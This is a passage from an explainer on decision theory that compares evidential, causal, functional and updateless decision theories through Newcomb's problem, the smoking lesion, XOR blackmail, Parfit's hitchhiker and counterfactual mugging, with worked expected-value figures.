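Lewis accused EDT of managing the news and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". An ostrich with its head in the sand doesn't see the danger but is no safer.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. People still disagree about the right answer. Functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, using a formula with the same form as CDT's, so one-boxing doesn't have to come from a wish for good news. Evidentialists can also explain their rule without mentioning news. To work out how well you will do by taking one box, you should consider only the possibilities in which you take one box and ask how likely the million is among those.

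Critics need a case in which almost everyone agrees that the good news is worthless to support the charge. They thought the smoking lesion was such a case, since EDT seems to imply that Susan should not smoke.

### The tickle defence

Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT gives no such advice. If Susan is choosing rationally, the lesion can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, most plausibly by making her want to smoke. She can feel this craving (the "tickle") before she chooses, so she already has evidence that she has the lesion. Once she takes the craving into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

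Suppose that, whether or not they smoke, 85% of people with the craving and 5% of people without it get cancer. If 15 out of 16 smokers have the craving and only 1 in 16 non-smokers do, then 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. These percentages seemed to give Susan a reason to refrain. But Susan knows that she has the craving, so her chance of cancer is 85% whatever she does. With smoking worth 1 and cancer −100, as before, smoking has an expected value of 1 − 85 = −84 and refraining has an expected value of −85, so EDT recommends smoking.

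Statisticians say that the craving *screens off* the smoking from the cancer. In symbols, P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving). Smoking and cancer are still correlated in the population as a whole, but not among people with the craving.

The defence assumes that Susan knows her own desires and acts on them. Lewis and others objected that some people don't, and that a decision theory should still give them the right advice. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the example is unfair to it. If everyone followed EDT as the example assumes, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation for Susan to worry about. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

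### Why the defence threatens one-boxing

The same reasoning seems to apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose your beliefs and desires produce your choice, and the predictor based its forecast on them. If you know these beliefs and desires, your choice gives you no further evidence about the forecast. The probability that the opaque box is full is then the same whether you take one box or both, so EDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000.

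Eells welcomed this result. He wanted EDT to give the same advice as CDT without using causal notions. But evidentialists who favour one-boxing, such as Ahmed, need the tickle defence to work in Susan's case but fail in Newcomb's problem.

Evidentialists can point out that nearly everyone wants money, so wanting it doesn't distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers. The two groups differ in how they reason from this desire to a choice. The philosopher Paul Horwich argued that you may know your beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. If so, you learn something about yourself by choosing that a good predictor may already know. If a lesion affects your choice only through a craving, you have nothing of this kind to learn by choosing.

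Eells answered Horwich with a version in which you also notice which way you are leaning as you deliberate, and this leaning takes the place of the craving. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Simon Huttegger developed such a model for Newcomb's problem in 2023. He found that EDT and CDT can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you do.

The tickle defence doesn't seem to commit evidentialists to two-boxing in general, although it may do so with a predictor that uses only facts you already know about yourself. If you can observe everything the predictor relied on, you should expect your final choice to add no evidence about the prediction, and EDT will agree with CDT. But a predictor that could foresee even a last-second change of mind would know something you can't observe beforehand, so your choice would still be evidence.

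### Ratifiability

Jeffrey tried to get the causalist's answer in another way. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his original rule doesn't always identify the best act. He added the idea of a *ratifiable* act, one that still looks best once you have decided on it.

The idea depends on a gap between deciding and acting. You might decide to take one box and then, through some slip, take both. Suppose the predictor forecast your decision with 99% accuracy but couldn't foresee slips. Your decision then plays the same role as the craving in Susan's case, because once you know what you have decided, your action gives you no further evidence about what is in the box.

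| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| **You have decided to take one** | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **You have decided to take both** | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better whether you have decided to take one box or both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act, and on Jeffrey's revised view you should choose it.

The revision also has problems. In Death in Damascus, each city looks worse once you decide to be there, so neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. Jeffrey admitted in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. Joyce objects that the reason for caring about ratifiability is causal, so the revised theory is no longer purely evidential. The ratifiability rule also forbids one-boxing, so evidentialists who think one-boxing is right have no reason to adopt it.

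### XOR blackmail

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein described a case designed to avoid these defences. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. For simplicity, suppose the predictor is never wrong.

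The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that it isn't blackmail in the ordinary sense. The predictor did not put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

The homeowner has received the letter. If she pays, the letter can be true only if her house is sound, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it can be true only if she has termites, so she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If *t* is her credence that she has termites, the expected value under CDT is −$1,000,000 × *t* − $1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 × *t* for refusing.

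It helps to compare how payers and refusers get on over all the possibilities:

| | The house is sound | The house has termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She is someone who would pay** | gets the letter, loses $1,000 | gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| **She is someone who would refuse** | gets no letter, loses nothing | gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

If 10% of houses have termites, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000. Being a payer changes when the letter arrives, but not how many houses have termites.

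The tickle defence doesn't help, because even if the homeowner knows everything about her own desires, the letter still links termites to what she actually does. As *Functional Decision Theory* points out, ratifiability doesn't help either. Even if she has decided to refuse, she would think that paying by mistake would mean her house was sound, so only paying is ratifiable.

An evidentialist can reply that the homeowner should pay. An owner who gets this letter has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. The average losses include those of people who never received a letter, and the homeowner knows she received one. The evidentialist can also agree that the homeowner should have committed, before the letter came, to refusing, since that commitment would not have been evidence of termites. Causalists say something similar about committing to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

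The reply is consistent, but any good predictor who knows that she follows EDT can repeatedly take money from her by sending her well-timed good news. Soares and Levinstein consider the case fatal to EDT, although they expect some readers to be tempted to pay.

### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein give what they think is a clearer example of news management, without a predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide John's fate. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees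 red, and he has just seen a red light.

If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the brightness also varies, so that he never has the same experience twice, his credence in torture is about 86.7% if he pays. EDT therefore tells him to pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

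But the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture payers just as often as non-payers. John's dollar only buys him more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone who pays for false warnings of migraines so that real warnings will be less upsetting.

In 2021 Ahmed replied to the ostrich charge by questioning what it means. On the definition he prefers, an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend this, because learning that you had taken such a pill wouldn't be evidence that things were going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think John's payment is foolish.

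John's case is harder for evidentialists than XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, they can say that every homeowner who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, but in John's case they can't point to any group of payers who escape torture more often than comparable non-payers. Evidentialists might object that the case relies on memory loss, but Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a version without memory loss, in which twins are sure that they will make the same choices.

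EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the organizers will tell you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. The predictor forecasts both whether you will pay and which boxes you will take. If you learn what is in the box, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever you learn, and the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. If you stay ignorant, you will take one box and probably find a million dollars. So EDT recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because your dollar stops you from making a later choice that you now think is a mistake, while John's dollar doesn't affect any later decision.

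### Certainty about your own act

EDT also depends on what you expect yourself to do. Calculating P(S | A) involves dividing by the probability of A, so if you are certain that you won't do A, you would have to divide by zero, and EDT can't give A any value. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out this problem in 1977. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100 and are certain that you will take the $1. EDT can't evaluate taking the $100, so it recommends taking the $1, just as it would recommend any other action you were certain to take.

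Evidentialists usually answer that nobody should be completely certain of their choice, since they might slip or a cosmic ray might hit their brain and change it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case in which this uncertainty makes things worse. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse your choice, and if it does, you will need a check-up that costs $1,000. If you are almost certain that you would choose the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit you. Taking the $100 then has a value of about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so EDT tells you to take the $1.

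This problem arises only if you are almost certain beforehand that you won't choose the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only when your initial credence that you would choose the $100 is below about one in 110,000. With a credence of one half, the $100 is clearly better. An evidentialist can reasonably ask why anyone would be so sure of making such a silly choice. But EDT doesn't rule out such certainty, and someone who starts out that sure and follows EDT will take the $1, as she expected.

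Isaac Levi held that you can't have credences about an act while you are deciding whether to do it. This would remove the problem, but also the probability of A that Jeffrey's formula needs. Joyce, who defends CDT, makes the weaker suggestion that someone who regards herself as free doesn't have to base her beliefs about her own acts on her past behaviour, because her decision gives her new evidence about what she will do. An evidentialist could use this to reject the extreme starting point. She would have to be careful how far she took it, since her case for one-boxing depends on treating her own choice as evidence about a past forecast.

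## The functional view: choose the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in Susan's position. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends only smoking, and evidential decision theory (EDT), without the tickle defence, recommends only one-boxing. FDT's defenders think of an agent as carrying out a decision procedure, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an action. Other things may run the same procedure or contain a model of it, as a good predictor does. On this view, you should therefore compare what would happen if the procedure gave each possible output, and choose the output with the best results.

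### Two precommitments

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking problem, because the two have the same structure. In both, something you can't affect determines whether you get a large benefit, and you then choose whether to take a small one as well. Nozick had asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases of this kind.

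Yudkowsky answered by supposing that a causalist can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she wouldn't commit to not smoking, because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without lowering her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky concluded from this difference that the two problems differ in structure.

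A causalist can reply that the two problems differ only in timing, and that they are alike again by the time she chooses. Yudkowsky accepts that she reasons this way, but he points out that the predictor is just as good at forecasting people who haven't bound themselves, so people who simply decide to take one box do as well as people who committed to it. A causalist would pay for a commitment that one-boxers don't need. The argument shows that the problems differ, but a causalist can still deny that the difference matters once the boxes are full.

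Evidentialists have the opposite difficulty, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Newcomb's Soda. You drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. You get $1,000,000 if you drank the chocolate soda, and $1,000 if you eat vanilla ice cream. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

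| | Expected value of chocolate ice cream | Expected value of vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| **An evidentialist commits to a flavour before drinking** | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **An evidentialist chooses a flavour after drinking** | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Before drinking, she would commit to choosing vanilla, because her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. After drinking, she would choose chocolate, although her choice still has no effect on which soda she drank.

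Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all three settled on vanilla. Four answers are weak evidence, but they don't fit Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people give some weight to both causal and evidential value. The two problems have the same sums at stake, so anyone who took one box for this reason should also have chosen chocolate.

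### Two distant calculators

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference is that the predictor has a model of your reasoning and a lesion does not. They explain why this matters by comparing you and the predictor's model of you to two calculators working on the same sum.

Yudkowsky's earlier paper develops the comparison with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't worked out the answer. Someone reliable tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely. If you then see 669,186 on the Mongolian display, you can be sure that the other calculator shows the same number, even though no signal has had time to travel between them.

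An ordinary causal graph can't represent this. The calculators may have come from the same factory, but you already know everything about their physical state, so their shared origin gives you no further information. According to the graph, the two displays should then be independent. You would have to give a 25% probability to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and pay up to $25 for a ticket worth $100 if that happened, although in fact you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

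You still don't know one fact of arithmetic, the result of the multiplication, and both displays depend on it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for that result, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about the answer, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, though he doesn't mean that numbers physically affect objects.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence*. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. They distinguish this from two more familiar relations:

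- **Causation** is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on it both causally and subjunctively. But subjunctive dependence doesn't need a causal connection. Two civilizations on opposite sides of the universe could invent arithmetic separately, and their calculators would still agree.
- **Coincidence** is not enough. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

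A predictor can be wrong, just as a cosmic ray can make a calculator display the wrong number. Such errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it. The predictor also doesn't have to copy your reasoning step by step. Yudkowsky argues that a quick calculation can reliably give the result of a slow one. His example is the story that Carl Friedrich Gauss, told at school to add the numbers from 1 to 100, saw at once that the answer was 5,050. If Yudkowsky is right, a predictor could be very accurate without the conscious simulation that Neal's causal argument for one-boxing requires, and FDT would still recommend one-boxing.

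### Where the theory came from

Several philosophers had already defended parts of this view. In 1994 David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep an assurance even when breaking it would be better for you at the time. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argued that even causalists should take one box if their model of the decision includes how their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions. In the toxin puzzle, someone will pay you tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. Spohn applied the same idea to this puzzle and concluded that you should drink the toxin.

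Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defended one-boxing in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, arguing that a choice can be a means to an end without causing it. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued that machines, including people, can make real choices even in a deterministic universe. This matters because, under FDT, you choose the output of a procedure even though the procedure may already determine that output.

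FDT's direct predecessor is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky summarized in his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Soares and Fallenstein developed the idea further in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They wanted a decision theory that advanced AI systems could approximate, and argued that neither CDT nor EDT was suitable.

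Functional decision theory (FDT) got its present name in 2017, in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. The Journal of Philosophy published a revised version of one of these papers, by Soares and Levinstein, in 2020. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the 2017 version, timeless decision theory made the mistake of conditioning on observations. An agent first ruled out every possibility that conflicted with what she had seen, then compared her options. FDT avoids this, and MIRI describes it as a generalization of the updateless theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

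### The formula

Let D be the output of your decision procedure in the situation you face. The three theories can then all use a formula of the same form:

- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S | do(Act = A)) × u(A and S)
- FDT: F(A) = Σ P(S | do(D = A)) × u(A and S)

EDT treats the act as something you have learned. CDT intervenes on the act and changes only what the act causes. Soares and Levinstein summarize how FDT differs from CDT as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." FDT intervenes on the output of the procedure and changes everything that depends on that output, including your act.

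The graph for FDT has to show logical dependence as well as causal dependence. Nobody has a general method for drawing such graphs, and setting D to an output other than its actual one means supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the theory's main drawback compared with CDT, but they think the dependencies are clear enough in the standard problems.

Your model of the world contains a variable for the result of the calculation you are doing. This doesn't make the formula circular, because you don't need to know the variable's value in advance. You set it to each option in turn, compare the outcomes, and act on the best option.

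Under FDT, you choose an action by considering what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different answer. FDT is not a method for choosing the procedure itself, so you don't consider what would follow if you had been born with a different procedure.

In many everyday decisions, the only things that vary with your act are the things it causes. A student deciding whether to study for an exam usually isn't dealing with a predictor, and all three theories give her the same advice. The theories can disagree when her choice is linked to something it doesn't cause.

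### Newcomb's problem on the graph

In CDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, your character influences the forecast and your act. FDT's graph replaces your character with D, which has arrows to your act and to the forecast. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and your winnings depend on those contents and your act.

A causalist intervenes on the act, which is downstream of D, so the forecast stays the same. Someone who follows FDT intervenes on D, which changes both the act and the forecast.

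Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If D is "take one box", you take one box and the chance that it is full is 99%. If D is "take both", you take both and the chance is 1%. The expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So you should take one box. EDT gives the same two figures, although *Functional Decision Theory* at one point misprints EDT's value for one-boxing as $999,000. The theories agree here because the correlation EDT relies on comes from a predictor who models your reasoning.

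Someone who follows FDT won't switch to taking both boxes at the last moment. She knows that she is going to take one box, so she is 99% confident that the million is there. But Yudkowsky and Soares explain that to evaluate taking the other $1,000 too, she has to suppose that her procedure has a different output. The predictor would then probably have forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. When she imagines her decision changing, she imagines an accurate forecast of it changing too, but she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

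This is also their reply to the dominance argument. A causalist compares taking one box with taking both while holding the forecast fixed. In their view, this is like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. If you instead hold fixed the link between the forecast and your procedure, switching to two boxes makes you worse off. They conclude that each theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't show which theory is right. That seems correct, but it also means that FDT's version of dominance doesn't support FDT.

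### A dominated option that pays

Soares and Levinstein look for a case where it is clearer that a causally dominated option is best. In Death on Olympus, Death has perfectly predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, as in Death in Damascus, but fleeing is now free. You can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Escaping Death is worth $1,000.

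| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You stay in Damascus** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **You flee to Aleppo** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **You climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than both alternatives in every column, so CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever you are, so you can only get $500 by climbing or $0 from either alternative. FDT and EDT therefore both recommend climbing.

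In Death in Damascus, some causalists recommend deliberating until your credences settle. That doesn't help here, because no credences make climbing look best. But a causalist who takes both boxes from a perfect predictor has already accepted that choosing a dominated option can be correlated with a better result. She may find the Olympus case more uncomfortable, but it doesn't add a new principle to the dispute.

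### Why Susan should smoke

In FDT's graph of the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from D to Susan's act, but none to the lesion or to cancer, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. If her procedure had a different output, she would act differently, but her risk of cancer would be the same. FDT therefore gives the same figures as CDT and recommends smoking.

Drawing this graph in full is harder than this suggests, because the lesion is supposed to make people want to smoke, so people with and without it have different goals and run different versions of the procedure. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent doesn't know which version she is running. The version that likes smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion, which has probability *p*. If smoking is worth $1,000, changing that version's output from "refrain" to "smoke" raises the expected value by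 *p* × $1,000 without changing *p*, so smoking is still better.

Yudkowsky gives another reason, using a version of the case with chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclined to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses. With the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. An evidentialist may think that if she decided not to chew, she probably wouldn't have the gene. But if everyone with the gene who reasons as she does made the same decision, not chewing would no longer be a sign that someone lacked it. Yudkowsky argues that she is imagining her own decision changing while the same reasoning leads everyone else to a different one. He thinks causalists make the same kind of mistake about the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

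### Lesions that affect the decision

FDT's answer is less obvious if a lesion affects how people decide, as in Neal's version of the smoking case. Soares and Levinstein discuss such a case, Joyce's Murder Lesion. You can shoot a despot. Killing him will improve life in your country, which is worth 10. If you shoot and miss, he will take revenge, which is worth −30. Not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

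Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the average result of shooting is about −16.7, so EDT recommends not shooting. FDT might seem to recommend the same, since the lesion is clearly connected to what people decide.

Soares and Levinstein reply that a lesion can't change the output of a function, any more than it can change the answer to a sum. It can only affect whether the function controls what you do. They suppose that some people automatically shoot or automatically hold back, and that the rest follow FDT. They also suppose that people with and without the lesion are equally likely to follow it. FDT's advice makes a difference only to those who follow it, and one in five of them has the lesion. For them, the expected value of shooting is

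0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

So FDT recommends shooting, even though people who shoot do worse on average than people who don't. Soares and Levinstein think the recommendation is right, because the poor average comes from people whose actions the theory doesn't control.

The answer depends on the details Soares and Levinstein added to the case, and they accept that other versions may have different answers. If people without the lesion followed FDT less than three quarters as often as people with it, the same calculation would favour not shooting.

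FDT's recommendation about Egan's button, which kills all psychopaths, likewise depends on what psychopathy is and how it affects decisions. On Soares and Levinstein's preferred reading, a psychopath is someone who would do certain things in certain circumstances. Whether Paul is a psychopath then depends on the output of his procedure, and he should not press the button, because pressing it would mean that he was one. But psychopathy could instead be a condition that partly controls what people do, like the lesion in the shooting case. If that condition is as common among people who follow FDT as among everyone else, Paul should use his initial credence of 1% that he is a psychopath, and FDT recommends pressing.

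### One rule for four problems

The main claim its defenders make for FDT is that a single rule gives what they see as the right answer in problems where CDT and EDT each fail:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| **Smoking lesion** | smoke | refrain, unless the tickle defence works | smoke |
| **Twin prisoner's dilemma** | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
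| **XOR blackmail** | refuse | pay | refuse |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and your twin each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both of you run the same procedure, so it can't lead you to cooperate and your twin to defect. The only possible results are $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so FDT recommends cooperating.

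XOR blackmail shows how FDT handles observations. A letter asks a homeowner for $1,000 and links her response to whether she has termites. EDT and CDT both take the letter's arrival as given. Under FDT, she instead chooses what her procedure outputs when it receives the letter. The predictor modelled that output before deciding whether to send the letter, so her choice affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites. A procedure that pays therefore loses more on average than one that refuses, so she should refuse.

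A causalist also refuses, but for a different reason. Suppose the homeowner has termites, gets the letter and refuses to pay. A causalist says that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which would mean the infallible predictor was wrong. Someone who follows FDT says that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think this second answer properly accounts for the predictor's ability.

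They add that FDT needs no ratifiability rule, no model of deliberation that runs until credences settle, and no binding promises. Someone who follows FDT takes only one box without having committed to it beforehand, even when the boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the theory to someone for whom being fit is worth $1,000,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping each visit is worth $1,000 to her. A causalist may skip today's visit because going today won't make her go next week. Someone who follows FDT notices that she will face the same decision next week and will reach the same answer if nothing relevant has changed. She therefore treats today's choice as settling all the visits, and goes. But if she expects to be more tired or less motivated next week, the decisions differ, and going today gives her less reason to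 expect that she will keep going.

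## The updateless view: keep to the best policy

In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who follows FDT refuses to pay because she considers the possibility that no letter ever came, even though she is holding one. Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns this into a general rule. You use your *prior*, the probabilities you started from before you observed anything, to find the best policy for all the observations you might make. Then you do what that policy prescribes for the observation you actually made.

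### Choosing a policy

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish timeless decision theory, and tried to build an alternative from ideas then being discussed on the web forum LessWrong.

Dai models an agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program. For each possible output, the agent works out how the larger program would run if the agent gave that output for that input, and it picks the output with the best expected result. Its observations never lead it to set the probability of a possibility to zero. It can ignore possibilities that don't depend on its present output, but it must count the others, including some that contradict what it has observed.

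This first version chose an output for one input at a time, and Dai found a flaw in it in February 2010. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, illustrates the flaw with an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and asks whether you want $10 or $20. They also simulate what you would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and you get nothing unless the two answers match. Let *p* be your credence that you would have asked for $20 in the other case. Asking for $20 is worth $20 × *p*, and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − *p*), so you will ask for $10 if *p* is below one third. An agent that compares whole policies avoids this, because one of its four policies is to ask for $20 whichever way the coin lands, which is certain to pay $20.

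Dai therefore changed the theory so that it ranks policies. If O is what you have observed, P is your prior and π is a policy, the difference from evidential decision theory (EDT) is as follows:

- EDT: choose the act A with the highest Σ P(S | A and O) × u(A and S)
- UDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ P(S | π) × u(π and S), then do what π prescribes for O

The observation O appears in EDT's sum but not in UDT's. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that a UDT agent could therefore do the whole calculation once, before observing anything, and then just look up what to do.

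The formula uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but it could also be written with an intervention on the policy. In a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, although this makes no difference in the problems they discuss. The question of whether to evaluate your options before or after taking in the evidence is separate from the question of which links between a choice and an outcome should count.

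Despite the name, an updateless agent can follow a policy that responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, you state a probability that the ball will be red, and you score points for accuracy. The best policy is to say 1/2 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. Someone who updated in the ordinary way would give the same answers. Under UDT, these answers are right because they score best on average over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

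The philosopher Will MacAskill seems to miss this in one objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that the best policy according to the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when what you do after one observation makes a difference in cases where you don't make that observation.

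### Three cases

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you into town if you will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't force you to pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. She takes you into town, and you are now standing in front of the machine.

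Causal decision theory (CDT) and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because you are already safe and paying will only make you poorer. But if you know in the desert that you will reason this way, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you there. UDT compares the policies instead:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

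So you should pay, even though the driver has already saved you.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which is due to Drescher, you can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT recommends taking both, as usual. EDT now does too, because once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four possible policies have these values:

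| If you see two full boxes | If you see that the second box is empty | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take both | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take both | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, you leave behind $1,000 that you can see, even though the million is already in front of you and nothing can remove it.

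Many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, since in each case someone gives you a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that you will afterwards give up $1,000. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the spare $1,000 is vivid in the other, and because it seems wrong to cheat someone who saved your life. Schwarz, however, says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both transparent boxes is rational because you are guaranteed $1,000 more, although he agrees that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million.

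In both of these cases, the person who gives up the $1,000 has at least received something, but in *counterfactual mugging* the person who pays has received nothing. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The predictor now explains all this, tells you the coin landed heads, and asks for the $100.

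If you pay, you will get nothing in return, now or later. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend refusing. But before the toss, if the predictor is never wrong, the policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing, so UDT recommends paying. The predictor doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect. If it forecasts correctly with probability *r*, paying is worth $5,000 × *r* − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *r*), so paying is the better policy whenever *r* is above 0.505.

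Some people conclude that you should pay without using UDT. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and then your paying would cause the real person to receive $10,000. Neal uses this argument for one-boxing, and *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT can both recommend paying if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being the simulation. UDT recommends paying without relying on this argument, even if you are certain that you are the real person and that the coin landed heads.

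### Plans and acts that agree

The main argument for UDT is that it makes you act as you would have planned to. An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if she would sometimes bind herself in advance to a different act from the one she will later choose. For example, you might set an alarm for six and then repeatedly snooze it. What you want has changed, because a few more minutes of sleep seem more valuable when they are close. In counterfactual mugging, you want the same things throughout, but learning how the coin landed changes what you choose.

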